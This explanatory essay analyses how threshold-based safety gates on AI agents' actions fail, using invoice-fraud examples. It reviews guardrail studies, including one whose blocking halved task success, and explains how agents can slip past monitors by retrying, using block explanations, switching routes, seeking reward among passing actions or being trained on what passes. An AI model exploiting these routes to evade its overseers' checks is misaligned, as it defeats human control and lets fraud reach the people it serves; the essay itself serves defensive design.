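Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score can distinguish this kind of lookup from an attack in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Within each case, the user authorises the same action with the same effect, and the only difference is whether the user or a legitimate tool supplies one required value. They used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, as scorers.

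When the value came from the tool, the score fell toward the attack-like end in all 24 cases under both scorers. The average drop was 1.18 with Llama (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.28) and 1.01 with Gemma (0.88 to 1.15). Nearly all of the drop came from the one value whose source had changed. With τ at zero, the change in source turned at least one pass into a flag in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never turned a flag into a pass.

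Ahad and colleagues then changed the action itself, so that the money would go to Mallory instead of Alice. This unauthorised action scored lower than the authorised one that used a tool, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score does contain information about attacks. The harmless change of source still moved the score further than the loss of authorisation did, by an average of 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. It had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

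They also tried every possible cut-off on these scores. Each case has several versions, so the counts below are larger than 24.

| Scorer and cut-off | Harmless versions flagged | Unauthorised actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, τ = 0 | 41 of 96 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no harmless flags | 0 of 96 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, τ = 0 | 53 of 96 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no harmless flags | 0 of 96 | 18 of 48 |

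A cut-off low enough to flag none of the harmless versions missed 75 percent of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5 percent with Gemma. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ahad and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same data they used to count the errors. The 96 harmless versions also come from only 24 independent cases, so the true rate of false flags could be above 10 percent even though none of these cases was flagged.

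The study also doesn't estimate how often a lookup triggers a false flag in ordinary use, because the researchers constructed the cases to isolate one change. The situation does arise, though. In 29 decisions from benchmark tasks without attacks, the user's request had more influence than the tools in 75 percent of cases where the user gave the value, and in 17 percent where the agent had to look it up. The researchers supplied the unauthorised actions themselves, so no agent chose them. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description and checked that it behaved roughly as reported. In their reconstruction, a flagged action causes the system to clean the outside text, which takes about 2.4 seconds, so a false flag may cause only a delay.

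The study also examined two guardrails that do more than apply a cut-off to this score. One of them, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to apply written rules to the text that influenced the action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones, separating them far better than any cut-off did. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind. Stopping may be reasonable when someone has tried to redirect a payment, but the payment to Alice that the user asked for still hasn't been made. In a separate test on 200 inputs, switching AgentWatcher on reduced successful attacks from 16 percent to none and task success from 60 to 28 percent.

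AttriGuard weakens the control that outside text has over the agent and checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. An exact match passes automatically, and most other calls go to a stricter review. The review blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised calls it received and 66 percent of the authorised ones. But 57.5 percent of unauthorised calls matched exactly and skipped the review, compared with 29 percent of authorised calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47 percent of authorised calls and 36 percent of unauthorised ones. The confidence interval for that difference includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that AttriGuard blocks authorised calls more often, but it also provides no evidence that AttriGuard blocks them less often.

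AttriGuard looked better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block. They ran 14 tasks five times each with a conflicting instruction in the outside text. The unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised proposal, the agent still did what the user had asked in 12 of 13 runs. After it blocked an authorised proposal, the agent failed to achieve the authorised result in all nine runs. The harm from a false block therefore depends on whether the agent can finish the task another way, which a score for the original proposal doesn't measure.

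### Adding context without counting it twice

An agent or staff member often knows things that the scorer doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, each piece of this knowledge multiplies the odds of harm by its own likelihood ratio, just as the score does.

Suppose 1 percent of invoices are forged, so the odds of forgery are 1 to 99. An invoice arrives with a new bank account number, which is ten times as common on forged invoices as on genuine ones. The odds become 10 to 99, and the probability of forgery is 10 ÷ 109, or about 9 percent.

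Now suppose the scorer has already used the new account number to reach its 9 percent. The agent then sees the same number in the email and multiplies the odds by ten again. The odds become 100 to 99, and the estimated probability of forgery rises to about 50 percent, even though the agent has no new evidence about the invoice.

If s is the score and e is some other piece of evidence, the correct calculation is

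(prior odds) × [P(s | harm) ÷ P(s | safe)] × [P(e | s, harm) ÷ P(e | s, safe)].

The last factor is how common e is among harmful actions with this score, divided by how common it is among harmless actions with the same score. If the scorer has made full use of the account number, the factor is 1 and the agent should leave the probability at 9 percent. If the scorer has used it only partly, the factor might be 2, which would raise the probability to about 17 percent. The agent might instead find a signed letter about the new account in a folder the scorer never received. If such a letter is 50 times as common with genuine invoices as with fraudulent ones, the probability falls from 9 to 0.2 percent. This is below the 0.5 percent cut-off for a £4,000 invoice, so the agent should pay.

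The same mistake can make a forged invoice look safe. A calibrated probability of 9 percent already includes the base rate of 1 percent. If an agent adjusts for the base rate again by multiplying the odds by 1/99, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent, and the company would pay an invoice it should have stopped.

Some scores should get very little weight even when the agent counts them correctly. In the matched comparison by Ahad and colleagues, Llama with τ set to zero flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions and 30 of 48 authorised ones. An unauthorised action was only 1.2 times as likely to be flagged as an authorised one. If 1 percent of actions are unauthorised, a flag raises the probability that an action is unauthorised from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

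To do any of this, an agent has to know which information went into the score, and a score of 0.2 alone doesn't include that. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents combine scores with context well in practice.

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of overlapping evidence. It scores calls to skills, the installable tools that agents use, and distinguishes what a skill can do from whether a particular call to it is dangerous. A skill that runs commands can do a lot of damage, but using it to list the files in a folder is harmless.

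Their system scores the skill's capabilities from its permissions, description and origin. A second score is based on the wording of the request and the details of the call, plus up to 0.25 for context. The context covers how trustworthy earlier tool outputs are, how risk has built up over earlier steps, and whether untrusted data is about to reach a risky action such as sending a message. It can raise the score substantially only if the request and the skill fit each other.

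Zhang and colleagues measured what context adds to a risk score on 500 calls, 17 percent of which were high-risk. When the score used only the request and the call, 14 of the 50 highest-scoring calls were high-risk. Adding all three context signals raised the count to 16, and removing any one of them left it at 16. The overall ranking was weak even with all three signals (a rank correlation of 0.130) and got weaker without the signal for earlier steps (0.098).

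They describe the context signals as "partially redundant", so an agent that received the three signals separately and treated them as independent warnings would count some of the same evidence more than once. The experiment doesn't prove that the signals overlap, because the small effects could also result from the limit of 0.25 on what context can add.

Context helped more with a kind of attack the developers had held back until the end. On 450 calls involving planted instructions, the 45 highest-scoring calls included 18 high-risk ones without the context signals, 24 with them, and 25 when the capability score was also added. Choosing 45 calls at random would find about 16. On familiar kinds of call, the corresponding counts were 5, 8 and 9, and using the capability score alone gave about 9.

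The combined score was also less well calibrated than the contextual score on the familiar calls, with an expected calibration error of 0.277 compared with 0.216. This finding isn't firm, because other results in the same paper put the error of a combined score at 0.081 on the same calls, apparently with different settings. Zhang and colleagues also had no records of actual harm, so they measured calibration against a risk target they constructed for each call. The label (allow, escalate or block) makes up 65 percent of the target, and a rule based on factors such as permissions and context makes up the rest. The scorers use some of the same information, so their scores may match the target better than they would match real harm. When Zhang and colleagues used only the labels, the methods still ranked in the same order at finding high-risk calls.

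### Harm from steps that all pass

A gate that examines one action at a time can approve every part of a plan that the company would have wanted to check. Suppose the agent has a batch of 50 invoices to pay, each for £4,000 and each with a 0.4 percent chance of being forged. Every payment is below the 0.5 percent cut-off, and the expected loss on each is £16, less than the £20 it costs to check one. For the whole batch, the expected loss is £800, and if the risks are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one invoice is forged. If a clerk could check the batch for £100, the company should have it checked, but no single payment triggers the gate.

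In other plans, the harm comes only from the combination of actions. An agent might copy a payroll file into a project folder and later share that folder with an outside contractor. Copying files between internal folders and sharing project folders are both ordinary actions. A scorer given only the second action can't detect that salary data is about to leave the company. Raising τ wouldn't help much, because a gate strict enough to block this action would also block ordinary folder sharing.

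*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with untrustworthy tools, using a benchmark of 1,970 episodes built for the purpose. The agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then proposes a final call. In the harmful episodes, the tool behaves plausibly during the trials and causes damage only when the final call combines certain settings. Matched safe episodes keep the same task but restore the safeguards missing from the harmful call.

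Their defence, VISTA-Guard, turns each episode into a structured record. One part summarises the trials, including how many warnings the tool gave and how often it returned the wrong object, and the other describes the final call. A language model trained on labelled episodes uses the record to produce a risk score r, and whether the call runs depends on a cut-off for r. To find out which information mattered, Yan and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1 8B, on different versions of the record.

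| Information given to the model | Harmful calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Trials only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Trials as raw text | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| Full record without the state score | 13.7% | 21.7% |
| Full record | 4.6% | 18.8% |

When the model was given only the final call, it avoided accepting harmful calls by rejecting almost every call. With the full record, it accepted far more normal calls while missing about the same share of harmful ones.

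The "state score" in the table is a single number that summarises the trials, where higher means riskier. It starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.55 each time a probe detects something suspicious, by 0.15 for each strong mismatch, and by 0.10 for each phase in which the tool was visibly triggered. It falls by 0.25 for each wrong object and by 0.30 for each warning. The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

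Yan and colleagues' formula rates a tool as safer when it has warnings because, in their training data, malicious tools could appear unusually clean and honest ones sometimes had dropped connections or other small faults. A warning can still be a bad sign in a particular episode, but a fixed formula cannot separate those cases from the rest.

In one of the paper's own examples, a document editor gave two warnings about inconsistent data during its trials. The agent then proposed to export a shared document with change tracking turned off. The published formula gives a state score of 0.20 − 0.60, which is raised to the lower limit of 0. That corresponds to a perfect safety score of 1, so a gate based on it would pass this harmful call at any threshold τ. The trained model, which received the warning count and the details of the export along with the state score, assigned the call a risk of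 0.562 and rejected it.

This is why VISTA-Guard gives the model the state score alongside the raw counts instead of applying a cut-off to it. Yan and colleagues want the model to use the other fields to learn when a warning increases the risk and when it reduces it. (The formula may not match their software exactly, since another printed example, with one warning, has a state score of 0.08 where the formula gives 0.) The final decision still comes from a cut-off on one number, but the model can use the whole record first.

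The state score is calculated from counts that the model can already see, so it adds no new information and, by Bayes' theorem, should add no further weight. It may still help by saving the model some work, and the table suggests that it does, although the results varied widely between the five rounds of testing. A model trained on thousands of examples containing both the counts and their summary can learn how much they overlap, but an agent that first sees a score in its instructions has had no such training.

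The details in the full record may matter more than their order. A classifier that used ten summary numbers accepted 43.8 percent of harmful calls and rejected 36.3 percent of normal ones, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that summaries discard the order of events. But a simple model based on word frequencies, which largely ignores order, accepted 9.1 percent and rejected 17.7 percent when it received the same record as VISTA-Guard.

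In another classifier trained on summary numbers, the length of the final call's settings accounted for 69 percent of the measured importance, while each feature of the trials accounted for less than 0.1 percent. The way the researchers built the benchmark may have made harmful and safe calls differ in length, which would make the task easier than with real tools.

The best version of VISTA-Guard, built on the model Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2 percent of harmful calls and rejected 5 percent of normal ones on this benchmark. On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools, it accepted 2.4 percent of harmful calls but rejected 25.5 percent of normal ones. At these rates, if 1 percent of calls were harmful, fewer than 4 percent of its rejections would be correct.

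## Does Goodhart's law apply to a cut-off as it does to a score being maximised?

Goodhart's law is usually illustrated with a measure that people try to maximise. A gate makes less use of its score, because with τ at 0.3, actions that score 0.31 and 1.0 both pass. This may somewhat reduce the damage the law does to a gate, but an agent can still seek out the scorer's mistakes without aiming for a high score.

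The best-known classification of Goodhart effects starts from a cut-off. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal, can see only a measure of it, and permits every state of the world in which the measure is at least c. This is a gate with s as the measure and τ as c. They distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

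### Four variants in the office

A high score reflects both true safety and luck. Suppose two payments are equally risky, but the scorer happens to overrate one because of its wording. The overrated payment is more likely to reach τ, so the payments that pass are, on average, less safe than their scores suggest. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure.

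In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and safety no longer holds. Among ordinary invoices, those with fewer warning signs are safer, so a scorer may learn to subtract points for each sign. If the company raises τ until only spotless invoices pass, many that pass may be nearly blank forms, which have no warning signs because they have hardly any content. A simplified formula can also work only over the usual range. If each supporting document adds to the score, the formula may work well for invoices with one to three documents and badly for an invoice with forty.

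The company can also break the relationship itself, which is causal Goodhart. Suppose genuine invoices usually quote an order number and the scorer gives credit for one. To reduce false blocks, the company has its software add an order number to any invoice that lacks one. This raises scores without making any forged invoice genuine, and the order number no longer helps to tell the two apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

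Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. A forger can study the company's genuine invoices and copy the features that raise the score. The company can also create the problem itself by rewarding the agent for each payment that passes, since the agent may then learn to tailor its proposals to the scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of incentive to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

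A cut-off is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, even if nobody reacts to it. The other two variants require someone to act on the measure or on what it measures.

### True safety plus error

The regressional variant has a simple mathematical form. Write the score as

s = V + X,

where V is the action's true safety and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so 0 stands for an average action, and let their standard deviations be σ_V and σ_X.

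To find the average true safety of actions that score exactly t, choose a constant k that makes V − ks uncorrelated with s. The covariance of V and s is σ_V², and the variance of s is σ_V² + σ_X², so k must be σ_V² ÷ (σ_V² + σ_X²). Because V and s are jointly normal, V − ks is then independent of s, and its average remains zero whatever the score. Therefore

E[V | s = t] = t × σ_V² ÷ (σ_V² + σ_X²).

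If true safety and error vary equally, k is ½, and actions that score 2 have an average true safety of 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". For a single gate, this correction changes no decisions, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. It matters if the scorer is more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose σ_V is 1 and σ_X is one third for established suppliers but 1 for new ones. Actions that score 2 then have an average true safety of 1.8 for established suppliers and 1.0 for new ones, so the company should set a higher τ for new suppliers.

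A gate passes every score from τ upwards, so the average true safety of the actions it passes is

E[V | s ≥ τ] = k × E[s | s ≥ τ] = k × σ_s × φ(τ ÷ σ_s) ÷ [1 − Φ(τ ÷ σ_s)].

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the score, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a given point. Every action that passes scores at least τ, so the average true safety of these actions is at least kτ and rises without limit as τ rises. If errors are normal and independent of true safety, raising τ always increases the average true safety of the actions that pass, though by less than it increases their average score.

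### When a stricter gate stops buying safety

Now suppose the scorer errs on a random 1 percent of actions, giving them scores high enough to pass any threshold. It scores the other 99 percent as before, with σ_V and σ_X both equal to 1.

| τ | Average true safety of passing actions, no misreadings | Average true safety, 1% misread | Share of passing actions that are misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 2% |
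| 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.42 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.05 | 98% |

The misreadings have little effect at low thresholds. As τ rises, the gate blocks more of the correctly scored actions but keeps all the misread ones, so average safety peaks when τ is near 2.5 and then falls towards zero, its level with no gate. At τ = 5, the company has blocked about 99 percent of the agent's work for almost no gain in average safety.

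The misreadings in this example are an extreme case of a heavy tail, where the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about E[V | s ≥ τ] as τ grows. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail) and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of τ, then E[V | s ≥ τ] returns to E[V], the average with no gate.
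- If the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | s ≥ τ] grows without limit.

A very high score needs high true safety (V), a large error (X) or some of each. If large errors are much more common than very safe actions, most very high scores come from errors, and the average V of the actions that pass is about the same as with no selection. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but selection can't lower the average while the error is independent of true safety, because a safer action is always at least as likely to pass as a less safe one.

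In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine the correlation between goal and measure among the highest-scoring options. They also first assume that error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), the correlation turns negative. The average value of the goal rises at first, then falls back to where it started.

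From this they derive a rule of thumb for how selective to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all options, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all options, and with 0.99 it is about 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, their corresponding formula would allow keeping as few as about one option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. The rule for heavy tails is rough, though. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the harmful effect appeared only among roughly the top one in four million options.

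A scorer's errors probably do depend on true safety, since some kinds of dangerous action are harder to recognise than others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For normal V and X with covariance c, they show that for large τ

E[V | s > τ] ≈ τ × (σ_V² + c) ÷ (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c),

provided that true safety varies more than the error does. Average safety then still rises without limit even as the correlation among passing actions goes to zero, a combination they call "benign". Without that condition, the numerator can be negative. For example, if the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, raising a high τ by one point lowers average safety by about a quarter of a point. But in that case the score is negatively correlated with safety over all actions, so a test on ordinary data would show that the scorer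 is worse than useless.

Heavy-tailed errors that depend on true safety are harder to detect. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest overestimates tend to fall on the actions with the lowest V. As τ rises, average true safety falls to its minimum. A payment scorer would behave like this if its largest overestimates were for the most professional forgeries. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the goal falls without limit as the measure rises, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. A company could check its scorer's average error and the spread of errors at every level of safety and still miss the problem.

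Even light-tailed errors can limit how much a stricter threshold improves safety. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad options, and noisy but right on average for middling ones. With such a scorer, the highest scores come mostly from middling actions with large positive errors, so beyond some point raising τ no longer increases average safety.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two reward models' ratings, using 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most sets of ratings looked roughly normally distributed, though one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors in the ratings are light-tailed too, but it doesn't prove it, and scorers for agents' actions may differ from models that rate chat answers. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that optimising too hard for small reward models lowers true quality.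 Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. If so, light tails alone won't protect a cut-off from Goodhart's law.

A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, but a cluster of harmful actions near the top of the scale is an equivalent problem. For example, an intermediate formula gave the harmful document export described earlier a perfect safety score.

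### Why a gate can be milder than a maximised score

Most gates are much less strict than this. Harm is usually rare, so a gate has to pass nearly every action for the agent to get any work done. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If a score had a correlation of 0.9 with true safety, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb would let a company keep as few as half of all actions, and a gate that passes nearly everything keeps far more than half.

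In the example with 1 percent of actions misread, maximising the score is much more likely to select a misread action than applying a cut-off. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a 63 percent chance of picking a misread action, because it always picks one if any are present. With 1,000 candidates, it is almost certain to pick one. If the agent instead picks at random among the actions that pass a gate with τ = 0, the chance is 2 percent, however many candidates there are.

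El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated how badly maximising a measure that looks good can turn out. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommendation algorithm and compared a measure of user satisfaction with the true value. The measure underestimated how much people's tastes would drift towards whatever they had been shown, but its correlation with the true value was 0.8. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best true value was 56,539.

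A gate avoids this particular pressure because it gives no extra credit above τ. For the same reason, it treats an action that barely passes the same as one that is almost certainly safe, even if the agent could easily have chosen the safer one. Kwa and colleagues point out a similar problem with limiting a reward to a fixed range, which can prevent catastrophic Goodhart but would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

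A design called a quantilizer makes the argument for moderate selection precise. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10 percent. That fraction is measured by probability under the base distribution, which also sets the relative odds of the actions within it.

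The selection makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be without the selection (10 times for q = 0.1), even if the ranking is completely wrong. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

The same argument applies to a gate if the agent picks among passing actions with the same relative odds as before. A lenient gate with a bad scorer then might not reduce harm, but it can't increase it much. If 95 percent of proposals pass, harm can be at most 1 ÷ 0.95 times its original rate, an increase of about 5 percent, even if the scorer makes every possible mistake.

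The comparison is limited because a quantilizer fixes the share of actions it considers, whereas a gate fixes τ, and the share that passes varies from task to task. If only one in a thousand of the ways to finish a task reaches τ, the bound on harm is 1,000 times the original rate. The factor can also compound over a long task. If 95 percent of actions pass at each step, a particular sequence of 50 steps could become up to 13 times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games.

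MIRI also discusses the objection that an agent looking for a merely good enough action may still maximise, because maximising is often a very effective way to meet a minimum. A quantilizer may avoid this because it picks at random from a distribution in which extreme strategies are rare. A gate lacks this protection because it sets a minimum score but lets the agent choose among the passing actions by any rule, including picking the one with the highest reward.

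### An agent that looks for the best permitted action

Suppose the office agent earns a reward for settling invoices quickly, and a supplier's invoice arrives with new bank details that are forged. The agent considers five actions. In this table, true safety and the score run from 0 to 1, and τ is 0.3.

| Action | Reward | True safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the invoice for a clerk | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
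| Ask the supplier's known contact, then pay tomorrow | 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Pay the account already on file | 6 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Put the new account on file and let tonight's payment run use it | 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Pay the new account now | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without a gate, the agent pays the new account immediately. The gate blocks this, so the agent takes the highest-reward action that passes, which is putting the new account on file. The money still goes to the forger a few hours later. The scores for four of the five actions were accurate to within 0.1, but the agent chose the fifth, whose score was much too high.

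Other ways of choosing would have done better here. An agent that maximised the score would have left the invoice for a clerk, which is safe but gets little done. An agent that chose at random among the four passing actions would have picked the harmful one only a quarter of the time. Pursuing the reward is the only thing that steers the agent towards the scorer's mistakes, and it does not need to know how the scorer works or try to get a high score.

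Raising τ to 0.7 would solve the problem in this case, because the agent would then pay the account already on file. But if the scorer had given the change of account details 0.85 instead of 0.60, the new threshold wouldn't have helped. A τ high enough to block that harmful change would also have blocked a safe option, payment to the account on file, which scored 0.80.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an older article on AI alignment in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same point about prohibitions in general. It describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. When they penalise other drugs, it starts looking for a new drug that isn't on the list. After each correction, the best remaining plan is often the one most similar to the plan they just ruled out,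 changed only enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The AI must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, so that whatever made the blocked action attractive also makes similar actions attractive. The range of possible actions must be too large for anyone to list all the similar ones. And the designers must lack a complete definition of what they want. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square works in almost the same way, but nobody can check all the ways an office agent could move money.

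One advantage of a scored gate over Arbital's list of penalties is that the scorer can give low scores to actions nobody thought to forbid. If paying the new account scores 0.2, paying half the sum to the same account will probably score low as well. But the scorer generalises from the features in its input, and the agent looks for actions with similar results, whose features may be different. Changing a supplier's record has the same result as paying the forger but may be scored as routine administration.

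Arbital concludes that designers should permit known good kinds of action rather than everything except known bad ones. In a comment on the page, one reader largely agrees about the danger but doubts that it will matter much. He thinks reasonable people won't build an AI that maximises something subject to an improvised list of exceptions, because such a design is unworkable for many other reasons. However, an agent trained to complete tasks, with a separate safety gate added afterwards, does resemble that design. How closely depends on how hard the agent searches for reward. The argument assumes that it searches hard, but this has to be tested by experiment.

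### Search, reward and the size of the errors

Each argument is correct for some agents. If an action's reward is unrelated to both its true safety and the scorer's error, then picking the passing action with the highest reward is equivalent, for safety, to picking a passing action at random. The quantilizer bound then applies, however many actions the agent considers.

The danger arises when the actions that the scorer overrates also tend to have higher rewards. Suppose one in every thousand passing actions is harmful. The rewards of the harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the harmful ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. About 10.5 percent of the actions with a reward of at least 3 are harmful, rising to about 42 percent of those with a reward of at least 4. Roughly one passing action in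 660 has a reward of at least 3, and one in 18,000 has a reward of at least 4. An agent that considers a handful of options will rarely find any of these, but one that searches through tens of thousands will often end up with a harmful action. This could happen even if every passing action scored only just above τ.

Harmful actions could well earn more reward in an office that rewards speed, because checking bank details takes time. The company could weaken this link between harm and reward by taking back the reward when a payment turns out to be fraudulent, but this works only for the frauds it discovers.

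Whether a safety margin can help depends on how likely very large scoring errors are. A harmful action passes only if the scorer overrates it by at least the distance between its true safety and τ, so raising τ means that only a larger error will let it through. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest among 100 candidates averages about 2.5 standard deviations, rising to 3.9 among 10,000 and 4.9 among a million, so a modest increase in τ can offset a much larger search. If the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³, the largest error is typically around 5 among 100 candidates, 22 among 10,000 and 100 among a million, and no practical margin can offset that growth.

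The number of actions an agent considers at the moment of decision may understate the size of the search, because training can also find the scorer's mistakes. If developers train an agent on task reward with the gate in place, the agent tries many actions, and training reinforces those that pass the gate and receive high reward. The agent's first proposal can then be an action that the scorer wrongly passes. Proposing a single action at a time, as SafePred's agent did in its experiments, therefore seems to limit the search only at the moment of decision.

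## How does a gate come to be gamed, with or without intent?

An agent can game a gate without knowing that the gate exists. If it tries again after each block, or if developers train it on the tasks it completes, actions that the scorer rates as safer than they are will make up a growing share of what gets through. To game the gate deliberately, the agent must know something about the rule and adjust its proposals to fit it.

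### Trying again after a block

Suppose the office agent has mistaken a forged invoice for a genuine one, and the gate blocks the payment. The agent's instructions are to settle the invoice, so it rewrites the request in good faith and submits it again. If the gate misses 5 percent of harmful variants and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95^n.

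If a gate misses 5 percent of the variants it should block, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 23 percent over 5 attempts and 64 percent over 20. To keep that chance at 5 percent over 20 attempts, the gate could miss only about 0.26 percent of variants, or one in 390.

A limit on attempts is therefore a safety setting, like τ. Even with a limit of three refusals in a row, as in Claude Code's auto mode, a gate with an independent 5 percent chance of missing a harmful action on each attempt would let one through within three attempts 14 percent of the time.

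Similar requests tend to get similar scores, though, which lowers the figures. In the table below, "partly shared" means that the scorer misses 41 percent of the variants for one in ten harmful plans and 1 percent of the variants for the rest. "Fully shared" means that 5 percent of harmful plans pass in any wording and the rest never pass.

| Attempts | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
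|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 5% |

All three gates have the same miss rate on a single attempt, so a test that tries each harmful action once can't distinguish them. A developer has to test repeated attempts at the same goal.

Detailed feedback makes an agent more likely to get a harmful payment through. Suppose the payment passes only if three features of the request all look ordinary, and each has about a 37 percent chance of looking ordinary in a random rewrite. The chance that all three do is again about 5 percent. An agent that learns only that the payment didn't go through starts afresh each time, so it has a 23 percent chance of success within five attempts. If the gate also reports which features lowered the score, the agent can keep the ones that already look ordinary and change the others. Its chance of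 success within five attempts is then (1 − 0.63⁵)³, or about 73 percent.

The explanations that SafePred gives to blocked agents have a drawback. An agent can use an explanation to make a payment safer, but it can also use it to change only what triggered the block. Withholding the explanation doesn't remove all feedback, because every pass or block reveals a little about the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) argues that secrecy is not a robust defence, because details of a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn them from its decisions.

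The second attempt may also go to a different gate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the US government, buy home loans from lenders. *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) cites an account in which Freddie Mac introduced credit-score cut-offs in 1995, and Fannie Mae was soon "besieged" by loans that met its own rules but that Freddie Mac had often already rejected. Fannie Mae quickly adopted the same cut-offs.

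A company with two payment routes could have the same problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed payments are harmful, and the gate on one route blocks 95 of these along with 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the agent resubmits every blocked payment through the other route, 95 of the 590 payments arriving there are harmful. That is a base rate of 16 percent, so a threshold chosen for a base rate of 1 percent would be much too lenient.

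### Training that rewards whatever passes

Training can produce the same result without retries. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's proposals are harmless and pass, 9.5 percent are harmful and blocked, and 0.5 percent are harmful and pass. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of proposal by its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. Blocked proposals get zero reward, so they disappear after one round.

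If every proposal that passes earns the same reward, training with the gate makes the agent submit far fewer harmful proposals but barely changes how many get through. Before training, 10 percent of all proposals are harmful, and harmful proposals that pass make up 0.5 percent of the total. After training, only 0.55 percent are harmful, but all of them pass. If a harmful proposal that passes earns 1.5 times as much as a harmless one, perhaps because it skips a slow check, the harmful share grows every round, reaching 24 percent after ten rounds and 95 percent after twenty.

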